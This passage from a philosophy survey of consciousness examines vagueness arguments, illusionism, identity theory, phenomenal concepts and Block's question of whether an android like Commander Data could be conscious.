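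Mannino also objected that he doesn't need a definition in terms of algorithms, because he has pains and can say that *this* is what he means by "pain". Even if the word is vague, what he is pointing to still exists. Tomasik replies that pointing works for electrons because all electrons are physically alike, but minds differ. If "consciousness" means exactly what Mannino is pointing to, any mind slightly different from his lacks it. If it also covers similar things, pointing can't settle how similar they must be or in what respects.

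Tomasik makes a similar complaint about Schwitzgebel's definition by example, since nearly all the examples come from human minds. An image classifier trained only on deciduous and evergreen trees has to put a dandelion in one class or the other, and Tomasik would be uncomfortable relying on the answer. He adds that members of a religion can agree quite well about which things have souls, but that this doesn't show that souls exist.

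These replies work well for snails and software, but less well for a toothache. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to count as bald, but a doctor can still find out why a particular man lost his. Similarly, a person can ask why a process in their own tooth and brain hurts without knowing which other creatures "pain" applies to. The two sides in Tomasik's dialogue come close to accepting this. Near the end, Intuition says that Iceland is plainly a freer democracy than Stalin's Russia was, although no one can say where to draw the line between free democracies and other states. Both sides agree that consciousness can have fuzzy boundaries and still be vividly present to whoever has it. Tomasik thinks this supports reductionism, but it also allows someone to raise the hard problem about the clear cases.

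### Anthis's argument from vagueness

In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis (2022) tried to turn the point about vagueness into a formal argument, so that neither side would have to rely on intuitions or analogies. Under the argument's definition of existence, a property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort the vast majority of things by whether, and how far, they have it.

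1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like", or by pointing to examples.
2. Those definitions are too imprecise to sort all possible things into conscious and non-conscious.
3. Questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?" assume that there is a precise answer.
4. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
5. A property that nobody could use to sort things, even with unlimited knowledge, doesn't exist.
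6. So the property of consciousness doesn't exist.

Suppose engineers build a sophisticated AI system and understand every detail of it. Anthis asks what they would then check for to decide whether it is conscious, and thinks there is no reasonable answer. On this view, it is meaningless to say that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious.

Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness don't exist in this sense either. This makes the conclusion milder than it sounds, because raincoats still get wet and people can explain how. Anthis doesn't deny that each of us can refer directly to our own experience, only that this gives us a general property to look for in others. Anthis illustrates this with an invented word, "baltad". Somebody shows you a sheet of shapes, points to one and says, "That is a baltad." You can't tell which of the others are baltads, and if the speaker has no hidden definition,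 there is nothing to find out.

But people can sometimes pick out a kind of thing by pointing before anyone can define it. They did this with water, and chemists later found that rain is the same substance as the liquid in rivers and that clear alcohol isn't. The chemists could do this because the samples of water shared a structure. Anthis could reply that people still had to decide to use "water" for that structure, as astronomers decided to keep "star" for balls of plasma rather than planets. That is partly right, but the decision about water was sensible only because the samples shared a structure. We would have to study brains to find out whether experiences do too.

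Anthis partly concedes this in a footnote. The vagueness would hardly matter in practice if people always reported losing all feeling when scientists switched off a certain brain circuit, and AI systems reported feelings only when engineers installed the same circuit. Anthis thinks such a discovery extremely unlikely. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what scientists will find, which semantics can't establish.

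The second step of the argument causes more trouble. A realist will say that someone who knew everything would know whether the engineers' system felt anything, however badly people define the word. Anthis agrees that the whole argument depends on whether we accept the intuition that consciousness exists as a specific thing, so it doesn't avoid the clash of intuitions. Papineau, whom Anthis quotes, takes a middle position. He thinks there is nothing vague about how it is for an octopus with an injured arm, but that human concepts such as "pain" aren't precise enough to determine whether they apply to it. This view keeps most of what is plausible in Anthis's argument without implying that there is nothing to describe.

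### Looking for the trick

Tomasik and Anthis question what the word "consciousness" covers, while illusionists question whether anything matches the philosophers' description of it. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares three responses to someone who seems to move objects by thought. We could believe it and either revise physics or look for a known force, such as electromagnetism, that explains it. Or we could conclude that it is a trick and find out how the person does it. Frankish recommends the last approach for consciousness. He replaces the hard problem with the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities when they don't.

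Many materialists hold that felt qualities are real but that people are wrong to think them private, indescribable and impossible to be mistaken about. Frankish calls this weak illusionism. He holds the stronger view that there are no felt qualities at all, only physical properties of brain states that introspection misrepresents as felt qualities. He calls these "quasi-phenomenal" properties.

Dennett, the best-known illusionist, compares introspection to a computer's desktop. Nothing inside the machine is shaped like a folder, but the user can control the machine by dragging a picture of one, without knowing how it works. Unlike the desktop, though, the brain has no user inside it looking at a screen, in Dennett's view. The illusion consists in what information the brain's unconscious parts can and can't get about one another, and it shows up in what people say and judge. Dennett compares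 a scientist studying reports of experience to an anthropologist visiting people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologist records what they believe about Feenoman but leaves open what, if anything, the stories are based on. Dennett also has the intuition that consciousness is not an illusion, and says of it, "I feel it, but I don't credit it."

One of Frankish's two main arguments is against the view that experience is non-physical. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, their belief gives us little reason to think that UFOs exist. Many who regard experience as non-physical accept that physical causes fully explain what people say and believe about it, so by the same reasoning those beliefs give us little reason to think that non-physical experience exists. Rovelli raised the same difficulty with his zombie twin. Type-B materialists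 can escape this argument, as they can Graziano's similar one, by counting feelings among the causes of the belief.

Frankish's other argument is for those people. He asks what remains of a felt quality once a materialist denies that it is private, intrinsic and indescribable. If all that remains is a physical property that makes people believe in felt qualities, the materialist is an illusionist without admitting it. He thinks most reductive theories explain why a creature would judge that it had feelings and then present this as an explanation of the feelings. That is a fair description of McDermott's theory. But a materialist can answer that what remains is the feeling itself, such as how a headache feels, which a person can notice without any theory about privacy. Frankish replies that if people thought of a headache merely as something they could introspect, they would not resist the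 idea that it is physical. But they might still resist because a headache and a diagram of neurons seem so different, and type-B materialists have an explanation for why they seem that way.

### What illusionists deny

The philosopher Galen Strawson called illusionism "the silliest claim ever made". Frankish replies in IAI's *The demystification of consciousness* that illusionists don't deny that consciousness exists but propose rethinking what it is. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish checked in September 2025, describes consciousness as real but "not what it seems".

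Frankish can say this because he uses "consciousness" for whatever is going on when people see, ache and dream. He compares everyday talk about feelings to a remark by a theatregoer called Lucy, who says that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Lucy is describing a fictional anguish, not the actor's gestures. Frankish thinks that people talk about the quality of their experiences in a similar way, though most of them believe that the quality is real.

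The comparison is harder to accept for pain. Lucy goes home after the play, but someone with toothache is both the spectator and Lear. Frankish can reply that the aversion, the distress and the inability to think about anything else are all real, and that they may be enough to make toothache bad. Many people will feel that this omits the main reason it is bad, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

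Critics often accuse views like these of defining experience away, denying it and failing to explain it, without separating the three charges. Tomasik does come close to defining experience away, because he replaces the question of whether something hurts with a question about which processes we choose to count as pain. Frankish doesn't, because he keeps the philosophers' concept of a felt quality. He denies that anything matches it, so the charge of denial is accurate, though he denies less than Strawson suggests. He wants to explain why people are convinced they have felt qualities, not how a brain produces them, and he says this work is still to be done.

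### Isn't an illusion an experience?

A person who hallucinates a tomato is wrong about the tomato but still has an experience of red. So illusionism in general faces the same worry as Graziano's theory, that only a conscious subject can be under an illusion. John Searle's version is that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish answers that "I seem to have an experience of green" can mean two things. It can mean that I have an experience that feels the way green feels, in which case the objection is trivially correct. Or it can mean that my brain represents me as having such an experience, which can be true even if I don't have one, just as a fuel gauge stuck on "full" represents fuel in an empty tank. Illusionists mean only the second. Explaining the illusion by appealing to real feelings in the introspective state would be circular, so they have to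 say in purely functional terms what it is for a brain state to represent a felt quality.

The same answer applies to the question of who is being fooled. If the brain doesn't need an inner spectator to watch its representations of tomatoes, Frankish sees no reason why it should need one for its representations of itself. Many simple subsystems together react to these self-representations, and only the whole organism is under the illusion.

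This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that illusionism is true. Nothing seems any way to a fuel gauge, and a critic will say that this is how it differs from a person. Hardy makes the problem more pressing, since it reports that seeing red feels like something. To explain why a person is under an illusion and Hardy isn't, Frankish would presumably begin with what their states do. A person's states set off many thoughts, motives and emotions, while Hardy's "yes" is followed by some more text. Frankish thinks that someone who knew everything about those effects, and about our introspective access to them, couldn't clearly imagine a creature with all of them and no inner life.

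He has only a sketch of how a brain might represent a quality that doesn't exist. People may have a general idea of a simple, directly known property, and an ability to recognise some of their own states, such as the one they are in when they look at a tomato. Together these would give them the idea of "that kind of felt quality". In the same way, a credulous guest at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm" is reacting to something real, such as a piece of cloth, even though there is no ectoplasm.

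Realists can appeal to Chalmers's claim that we know our experiences directly. Frankish thinks this makes experiences useless as evidence, because a person has to represent an experience to think about it, talk about it or remember it, and representations can be wrong. Knowing the experience directly would not guarantee that what the person thought or said about it was true. Realists find this objection less damaging than he does, since they claim only that people have experiences to describe, not that the descriptions are infallible.

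### Why the idea sounds absurd

Two lines of equal length look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in inverted arrowheads. They still look unequal after someone has measured them, even though people have no trouble accepting the measurement. Frankish expects the illusion of experience to persist in the same way, and Graziano makes the same point with the example of a girl who feels like a puppy.

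Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, argues that illusionists need to explain more than why people continue to feel that they have experiences. Most people also find it absurd to suggest that they don't have them, and almost impossible to consider the idea seriously. No ordinary illusion is like that. Kammerer thinks that illusionists should be able to explain this within their own theory, and that arguably none of the theories available when he wrote could. A theory on which introspection misrepresents brain states as simple qualities predicts that people will believe in those qualities, but not that denying them will sound like a contradiction. He offers a new theory of introspection to explain this.

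Illusionists might, for example, suggest that people think of every illusion as an experience that doesn't match the world. Anyone who tried to imagine an illusion of experience would then have to imagine an experience, so the idea would seem to contradict itself whether or not it did. Searle's objection would be another effect of the illusion. If something like this is correct, the apparent absurdity of illusionism is much weaker evidence against it than it seems. But this explanation wouldn't show that illusionism is true, and illusionists would still need their other arguments.

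### Do ordinary people see a problem?

In 2018 Chalmers called "the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem" the "meta-problem". It is one of the easy problems, so people who disagree about the hard problem can work on it together. Hardy, McDermott's robot and the attention schema can all be seen as attempts to solve it. Chalmers hopes we will also learn something about consciousness by solving it.

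But the meta-problem assumes that people think there is a hard problem. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether robots could see red or feel pain. Most of the philosophers denied both. The non-philosophers also tended to deny that robots could feel pain, but generally agreed that they could see red, so they may not think of seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of experience. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the work across cultures and argued that the philosophers' concept of experience isn't widespread. Critics reply that "seeing red" can just mean detecting red, which a robot can do.

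*Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz, 2021) tested the intuition more directly, using the philosophers' comparison between pain and water. Díaz told 58 people, recruited through Amazon's site for paid online tasks, that every pain involves activity in a certain area of the brain, and that where in that area the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar passage about water and H2O, then rated their agreement with two statements about each on a scale from 1 to 6. In a second study, with 64 people, some read only half of each passage and others read nothing beforehand. The table gives the percentages who agreed about pain (a rating of 4 or more).

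| Statement | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity fully explains the properties of pain | 81% | 81% |
| The feeling of pain is just brain activity | 79% | 77% |

In the first study, people agreed about as much with the statements about pain as with those about water. In the second, how much they had read made no significant difference, so the scientific passage probably hadn't pushed them into agreeing. Díaz concluded from four studies that the intuition behind the hard problem isn't widespread, and that when people do have it, its causes are unrelated to the nature of consciousness.

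The samples were small and the agreement was mild. The average rating for the statement that brain activity fully explains pain was 4.38 in the first study, not far above the midpoint of 3.5. In the second study, people agreed more readily about water than about pain, which suggests that some of them felt a difference. Any interpretation also has to account for the earlier surveys about Mary and about digestion, in which many people seemed to treat experience as special. Most people probably have no settled view, and a story like Mary's may bring out a puzzle that a question about neuroscience doesn't.

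Surveys like these weaken Chalmers's case for placing the burden of proof on Dennett. Illusionists such as Frankish, who think evolution may have built the illusion into everybody, also have to explain why so many people are content to call pain brain activity. Irvine thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some people have no such intuitions, and that existing answers to the meta-problem don't fit well with it. Mandik describes meta-illusionism, the position that illusionists are themselves under an illusion because they wrongly think everyone else is. Díaz's results give this position some support.

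But they don't settle the matter. Type-B materialists agree that pain is just brain activity but find it absurd to say that pain has no felt quality. To find out whether the illusion is universal, researchers would have to ask people whether their pains have felt qualities, and then persuade a sceptic that the participants understood the question.

### Is the problem one for science at all?

Love (2026) criticises Dennett in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*. He asks what first-person reports are evidence of if Dennett is right that our intuition of something more than function isn't evidence. He also finds it hard to say what would need explaining if the redness of red doesn't. The illusionist's answer to the first point is that reports are evidence of whatever causes them, just as a child's claim that cartoon animals are alive is evidence about how films look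 to children. In his second point, Love restates the intuition that Kammerer wants illusionists to account for, but doesn't argue for it.

Love thinks that scientific findings hold from no particular point of view, while experience exists only from a particular one, so asking science to explain experience is a category error. To test a claim about consciousness, he suggests replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" and seeing whether the claim becomes ridiculous. The title of an early article on integrated information becomes "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information". He concludes that scientists can neither establish nor rule out that a machine is conscious.

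The joke shows that some questions don't suit science, but not that this is one of them. The title would be just as ridiculous with "digestion" in place of "consciousness". Scientists often draw conclusions about things they can't observe. Love accepts research on how experience breaks down under anaesthesia, in which researchers infer from behaviour and brain recordings that a patient feels nothing. He is right that no measurement shows directly what someone feels. A materialist who identifies feelings with brain processes can accept this and say that the inference works because the measurement and the report are about the same thing.

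Frankish says materialists can resist the pressure towards illusionism if they are content to leave a gap between felt qualities and the brain unexplained, though some may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Frankish, a critic more or less accepts the gap, holding that qualities really exist in experience even though we don't yet understand how brain processes give rise to them. The preference for an explicable illusion would be easier to share if someone had already explained the illusion.

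## Experience identified with a brain process

Some materialists find it absurd to deny that headaches have a feeling, and implausible to define that feeling as something the brain does. They can instead take the type-B view that the feeling is a process in the brain, much as lightning is a movement of electric charge. Philosophers first defended this idea in the 1950s in a form that relied on a definition, which their successors dropped.

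### A table and a packing case

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place accepted the behaviourist analysis of knowing, believing and wanting as dispositions to behave. He thought this analysis failed for sensations and mental images, which seem to be inner processes, and asked whether accepting inner processes meant accepting something non-physical.

Most philosophers thought that experiences could not be brain processes, because people can describe their pains without knowing anything about brains, and because there is no contradiction in saying that someone has a pain while nothing is going on in their brain. Place agreed with both points but thought they showed only that experiences are not brain processes by definition. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what someone made the table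 from, and we have to look to find out. People can own tables without owning packing cases, but this table and the packing case are still one object.

Place also tried to explain why the argument was so persuasive. If every table were a packing case, the word "table" would come to imply "packing case". When two descriptions always apply to the same things, their meanings usually become connected, so unconnected meanings normally indicate two different things. He thought the rule fails when nobody can make both observations at once. A cloud, for example, looks like a fleecy white mass from a distance and a mist of droplets from inside. Similarly, nobody can discover nerve impulses by introspecting more carefully.

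A constant correlation between two things isn't enough to show that they are identical. The tides vary with the moon, but a record of the tides isn't a record of the moon. According to Place, we treat a flash of lightning and an electrical discharge as one event because the discharge explains why people see and report a flash. Consciousness would be a brain process if brain processes explained what people report when they introspect.

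Place's standard is too weak to decide the present dispute, because meeting it would not rule out two opposing views. Graziano and Frankish also expect brain processes to explain people's reports of experience, and infer that the feelings people describe don't exist. Chalmers expects the same and infers that experience is something beyond those processes.

Place is more convincing about after-images. Someone may see a green after-image when nothing in the room or in their skull is green. To infer that there must be a non-physical green object is to commit what Place called the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on an inner cinema screen. A person who reports a green after-image means that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light. This account needs no green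 object, but it still includes the experience.

### Something going on

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended Place's view mainly on grounds of simplicity. Science seemed to be on its way to explaining everything about organisms in physical terms, and he couldn't believe that sensations were the one exception. If they were, there would have to be basic laws linking feelings directly to arrangements of billions of neurons, whereas he expected basic laws to concern simple things such as particles. He also argued that saying sensations are correlated with brain processes still treats them as something separate, because a thing can't be correlated with itself, just as a detective can correlate footprints with a burglar but can't correlate the burglar with himself.

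The objection that worried Smart most came from the philosopher Max Black. If an after-image experience and a brain process are one event, a person who knows no neuroscience can still pick out that event, apparently by its yellowish-orange look. That look doesn't seem to be a physical property, so the brain process would have a non-physical quality.

Smart replied that such a person is reporting, roughly, that something is going on in them that is like what goes on when they are awake, with their eyes open, looking at a well-lit orange. This wording, which Smart called "topic-neutral", doesn't mention a special quality and leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, someone who has never heard of doctors can truly report that there is somebody in the room when the person there is a doctor.

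Smart's theory, like the account of the gene, is therefore as much a definition as a discovery. Chalmers credits Place and Smart with seeing that an identity needs this kind of support, but thinks the analysis has all the problems of type-A materialism.

The analysis depends heavily on the word "like". Many things go on in a person who looks at an orange, including a heartbeat, but a similar heartbeat at another time isn't an after-image, so the report must be about likeness in a particular respect. If that respect is how the experience feels, the analysis is circular, but if it is something else, someone has to say what it is. Smart thought people might be able to notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, but he wasn't sure of this, and he was less confident of his answer to Black than of his answers to other objections.

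Even if people do have this ability, the analysis leaves something out. Before Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she knows that what goes on in people who have orange after-images is like what goes on in them when they see oranges. If the reports meant only that, she would already understand them completely.

Smart also explained why the theory isn't a purely scientific hypothesis. Evidence can show that sensations depend on the brain and not on the heart or liver, but no experiment could decide whether they are brain processes or an extra effect that brain processes produce. He compared the second view to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as the shape of pterodactyl bones. Smart thought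 dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, had the same fault because it needs many unexplained laws connecting brains with feelings. The comparison supports his theory only if the identity of sensations with brain processes isn't itself an unexplained fact.

### An identity without a definition

Most later identity theorists agree with Smart's critics that no neutral description captures what "pain" means, but they still hold that science can discover that pain is a brain process. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, uses Francis Crick and Christof Koch's suggestion that visual experience depends on a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. If they are right, a materialist can claim that the felt quality of a visual experience is this kind of oscillation.

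The claim that experience is a brain process passes the circularity test because it isn't a definition. It keeps the ordinary meaning of "experience" and could turn out to be false, so it needs evidence. On Block's view, that evidence comes from what the identity helps to explain. For example, if ice is a lattice of H2O molecules, the lattice's open structure explains why ice floats on water. If ice were merely correlated with the lattice, we could explain only why something correlated with ice floats on something correlated with water.

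Papineau, in *Theories of Consciousness*, gives a more general argument, based on the worry about causes that Robinson attributes to Jackson. Pain makes people flinch, and if flinching has only physical causes, pain must be physical. Papineau thinks this argument is simple but became persuasive only in the twentieth century, when scientists had enough evidence for the claim about physical causes. The argument is strong for anyone who believes that pain makes people flinch. It supports the conclusion that pain is some physical property, but it doesn't establish which one.

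### Why was Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?

Even if the evidence favoured the oscillation, someone might still ask why the oscillation feels like seeing red. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, replies that "identities need no explanation". A person who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he had two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Papineau thinks people keep asking about pain because they haven't really accepted the identity. They still picture pain as something extra that the brain gives off, so they want to know why it does so.

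Chalmers sums up his objection as "no identification without explanation". He argues that other identities can be derived from the physical facts, including those involving genes, water, and even Twain and Clemens. Nobody could derive that an oscillation is a feeling in this way, so the identity theorist has to add it as an extra premise. The only other facts in nature that explain so much without having an explanation themselves are fundamental laws, and Chalmers concludes that the identity amounts to a fundamental law. Since his own theory also relies on basic laws, he thinks the identity theorist explains no more than he does.

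Papineau doubts that a derivation would add anything. If H2O expands on freezing just as water does, that is good evidence that water is H2O, whether or not expanding on freezing is part of what "water" means. He also mentions truths that nobody could derive from physics but that don't seem puzzling, such as "today is Tuesday" and identities involving people's names. "Today is Tuesday" is a weak example, because Chalmers and Jackson allow the person making the derivation to know when and where she is. Names are better examples if, as Papineau believes, they have no descriptive meaning that would let us work out whom they refer to. In that case, the lack of a derivation doesn't explain the special puzzle about pain.

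Michael Tye has a quicker way to dismiss the puzzle, which *The explanatory gap is not an illusion* (2001) describes and opposes. He holds that something needs explaining only if it can be explained, so if the identity between a feeling and a brain process cannot be explained, it leaves no gap. But dualists could use the same principle to excuse Chalmers's basic laws from explanation, so it gives materialism no advantage.

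Block is an identity theorist who still finds the identity puzzling, which makes things harder for Papineau. Block agrees that we can't explain why an identity holds, but he thinks it is at least as puzzling that a feeling *is* an oscillation as that the two go together, since one property would have to be both subjective and objective. We can sometimes explain how an identity *could* hold, by showing how two very different concepts pick out the same thing. He compares our position to that of people before Einstein, who couldn't have understood how mass and energy could be the same.

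Papineau could say that Block is still influenced by dualism. But Papineau thinks everyone is, himself included, which makes his diagnosis hard to test. If nobody ever fully accepts the identity, we can't find out whether the question would go away for someone who did.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quality and Content*, Levine largely shares Chalmers's dislike of unexplained necessities, but he thinks that a true identity involves only one thing, whatever the words mean. Block reports Levine's view that only some identities are "gappy". Levine suggests that our scientific concepts mostly point at things without telling us much about them, whereas our concept of a sensation gives us a substantial idea of what it refers to. Block answers that "orange is yellowish red" can involve two concepts this substantial, yet nobody finds it mysterious.

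### Two ways to think about a cramp

Even if nobody can explain the identity, materialists might still explain why it seems so unlikely. In their explanation, called the phenomenal concept strategy, they claim that people have two ways of thinking about their experiences, and that the gap lies between these ways of thinking, not between two things in the world.

Block borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, whose work in 1990 did most to establish the strategy. A person with a cramp can think of it as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction, or attend to how it feels and think of the same cramp as "this thing in my leg". Block argues that they can likewise think of the *feeling* of the cramp as a certain pattern of brain activity, or attend to it and think "this feeling". Subjectivity and objectivity would then belong to the concepts and not to the feeling itself.

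According to Loar, we use the second kind of concept when we recognise something. A hiker may learn to spot a certain kind of cactus and think "one of those again" without knowing any botany. The hiker recognises the cactus by its look, which is distinct from the cactus itself. But a pain is not distinct from how it appears to us, so Loar thinks that a concept of pain refers to pain directly. This would explain why no scientific description seems to imply that anyone is in pain. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* adds that however much physical information people have, they will always be able to think that *this* feeling might have been absent. On this account, materialists should expect people to find zombies conceivable even though zombies are impossible.

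Papineau suggests that when people think about an experience in this way, they either recreate it in imagination or recognise it as it occurs. If imagining red reactivates some of the brain areas that were active in seeing it, people would have to see red before they could imagine it. So Mary's brain would need to change when she first saw red. She would gain a new concept, but it would refer to a brain process she had already read about.

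Papineau also has an explanation for why brain descriptions seem to leave out the feeling. A scientific thought can refer to a pain without producing one, just as, he points out, thinking about measles doesn't cause measles. But imagining a pain brings back a faint version of it, while thinking about nerve fibres doesn't hurt, so it is easy to conclude that the scientific thought isn't about the pain. Papineau calls this mistake the "antipathetic fallacy".

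Papineau's account is a good explanation of one source of the intuition that experiences are distinct from brain processes, but it may not be enough. Chalmers reports that Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, because a thought that uses one contains the experience it is about. But people can refer to a word either by quoting it or by calling it the ninth word on a page, and nobody suspects that these are two different words, even though the description doesn't contain the word. Papineau would have to say that people make the mistake only when a thought contains something felt. That is probably right, but then the explanation depends on what is special about feelings.

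### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls the strategy perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, then argues that no version of it can succeed. The strategy depends on our concepts of experience having some special features. Physics has to explain why we have these features, and the features have to explain why we know things about experience that physical knowledge doesn't provide. Chalmers argues that no features can do both:

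1. We either can or can't conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves whose concepts lack the features.
2. If we can, physics doesn't explain why we have the features.
3. If we can't, any zombie we conceive of has them too.
4. Zombies don't share our knowledge of experience.
5. If zombies have the features but don't share our knowledge, the features don't explain our knowledge.
6. So either physics doesn't explain the features, or the features don't explain our knowledge.

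The second premise relies on the same principle as the original gap. If we can conceive of all the physical facts holding without the features, those facts don't make clear why we have them. Most type-B materialists accept this, because they deny only that whatever is conceivable is possible. In the third premise, Chalmers allows for a description of the features that doesn't mention experience, since zombies would automatically lack any features defined in terms of experience.

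The fourth premise is the crucial one. Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her room and seeing a tomato. She can now sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she can't learn what it is like. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the functional one. In our world a type-B materialist would side with the one who says yes, but in the zombie world the other one seems right.

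Chalmers applies the dilemma to the comparison with quotation marks by imagining an engineer who builds a system whose thoughts about one of its inner states contain that state. If the engineer swapped the state for another that does the same job, the engineer would have no reason to expect the system to notice. The system would know only that it was in *this* state, whichever it was. If the state is an experience from the start, replacing it with a different experience would change what the system knows, but then the engineer's plans haven't explained the experience. He considers Papineau's account too weak to explain our knowledge, and Loar's too rich for physics to explain.

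### Replies to the dilemma

The philosopher Katalin Balog denies that zombies would be wrong about themselves. She suggests that when a zombie talks about its "consciousness", the word refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Chalmers accepts that we may be able to conceive of beings with some other state that they know as intimately as we know experience. But he says people imagine zombies as having poorer inner lives than ours, not merely different ones. His argument needs only zombies of this kind to be conceivable.

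Murillo-Lara objects that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies don't share our knowledge of experience. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so if sharing our situation means having everything psychological that we have, they can't share it, whatever concepts they use. The objection seems right to me. Good eyesight helps explain how someone knows that there is a tomato on the table, but the explanation also requires the tomato, since a person with equally good eyes who hallucinates a tomato doesn't know this. Similarly, our special concepts might explain our knowledge together with the experiences they refer to.

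Chalmers would answer that this explanation includes experience, which physics hasn't explained. A type-B materialist would reply that experience is a brain process and so is already part of the physical description. That reply is consistent, but it assumes the identity. The strategy can show how things would look to us if materialism were true, but it can't give a doubter a reason to accept materialism.

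Chalmers thinks the most reasonable response for a type-B materialist is to admit that physics doesn't transparently explain the special concepts. Papineau accepts the dilemma. Someone who holds that identities need no explanation can say that having such a concept just is having a brain of a certain kind. Chalmers replies that this makes the strategy redundant, because whatever lets materialists accept an unexplained link between brains and concepts would also let them accept one between brains and feelings.

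Chalmers is right that the strategy doesn't establish the identity, but Papineau already has his argument about the causes of behaviour for that. He needs the strategy to explain why people resist the conclusion, which it can do even if every zombie would resist it too. Chalmers's dilemma shows that the relocation test remains in dispute for the identity theory, but he says explicitly that it doesn't show type-B materialism to be false. We can still ask why the process is felt, and whether that question is sensible depends on whether we can satisfactorily stop at an identity that nobody could derive.

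### Is Commander Data conscious?

Even someone who accepts that experience is a brain process in humans faces what Block calls the "harder problem". He illustrates it with Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court must decide whether someone who doesn't know how to reassemble Data may take him apart.

Block stipulates that Data's inner states cause one another and cause behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises in people. For example, damage causes something that works like pain, which causes moaning. But Data need not share the subtler features of human psychology that only scientists know about. Data's brain is made of silicon chips and is physically no more like ours than a toaster is.

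Block then argues as follows:

1. We have no reason to think that a being like Data is impossible.
2. Data's similarity to us in function is a reason to think that Data is conscious, though further discoveries could cancel it. For example, we might find that the states doing the work of pain were of the kind that controls blood sugar in people, which we don't feel.
3. Being made of different material isn't by itself enough to justify believing that Data is *not* conscious.
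4. We can't at present even imagine evidence that would justify a belief either way.

If experience is corticothalamic oscillation, then Data, who has no such oscillation, has no experience. But researchers would have found this identity by studying creatures with brains like ours, and at least two other identities would fit the same evidence, so whether Data has experience would remain open.

| Experience is identical with | Is Data conscious? |
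|---|---|
| The oscillation found in human brains | No |
| Either that oscillation or its silicon counterpart | Yes |
| The causal role that both of them play | Yes |

Levine made a similar point with his hydraulic aliens. Block also gives reasons why we couldn't have good grounds to accept either of the identities that would make Data conscious. The either-or identity goes against normal scientific practice. Molten glass hardens without forming a lattice, and scientists prefer to recognise two processes rather than say that freezing is either forming a lattice or hardening as glass does. The identity with a causal role explains too little. Suppose psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain were just its common-sense causal role, we could explain why people in pain say "ouch" but not why sounds seem higher to them.

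We could have grounds to believe only the identity between experience and some deep physical property that Data lacks. But Block insists that the others could still be true, since he has shown only that we couldn't know that they are. Materialists who take experience seriously are therefore committed to a fact about whether Data feels anything. The only version of their view that they could support with evidence implies that Data feels nothing, but they have no evidence against the versions on which Data feels something.

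The philosopher Brian McLaughlin thinks we do have a reason to deny that Data is conscious. We believe that babies have feelings, although they behave very differently from adults, because their bodies and brains are like ours. We would be much less convinced that a robot had feelings if it behaved exactly like a baby. McLaughlin infers that physical make-up matters more than function, so we should conclude that Data isn't conscious. Block answers that McLaughlin has given no reason to reject the two rival identities. The example of babies also supports less than McLaughlin needs, because it shows that having a brain like ours is good evidence of feeling, not that having a different one is good evidence against it.

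Under a functional definition of experience, Data would automatically count as conscious, but Levine rejected this shortcut for his aliens. The identity theory is better in one respect, because it doesn't settle by definition alone which creatures have feelings. But it doesn't yet provide an answer for creatures very different from us. Block notes that the octopus, which differs from us in both body and behaviour, raises the same problem in a more complicated form. A discovery about human brains might help with some machines, since silicon could perhaps support the same kind of oscillation, but the problem would remain for machines that lacked it.

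Papineau accepts that pain or the taste of chocolate can be identified with a physical property, but he doubts that "being like something" divides everything in the world into two groups, and he suspects that there may be no such division to discover. Researchers usually test a theory of consciousness by checking whether it picks out the states that people can recognise in themselves and recreate in imagination. If people had a sensitivity to ultrasound that guided their actions but that they could never notice, a theory that counted it as conscious would seem wrong. Yet most people think that cats and mice have feelings without being able to think about them. Being able to notice a state is therefore not the same as feeling it, and the usual test may check for the wrong thing.

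This is a serious criticism of the research, but it doesn't remove Block's problem. Papineau holds that only our words are vague in the case of the injured octopus, and the same may be true of Data. If so, the court would be asking about something real, even if it had no word, including "pain", precise enough to state the answer.

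## Rovelli's case that the problem rests on a dualist assumption

Papineau thinks people keep asking why a brain process is felt because they still picture the feeling as something extra. Rovelli makes the stronger claim that nobody could raise the hard problem without that picture. In an essay in the magazine *Noema*, published on 7 May 2026, he argues that Chalmers and his followers assume a gap between mind and body at the outset, so finding one later is no surprise.

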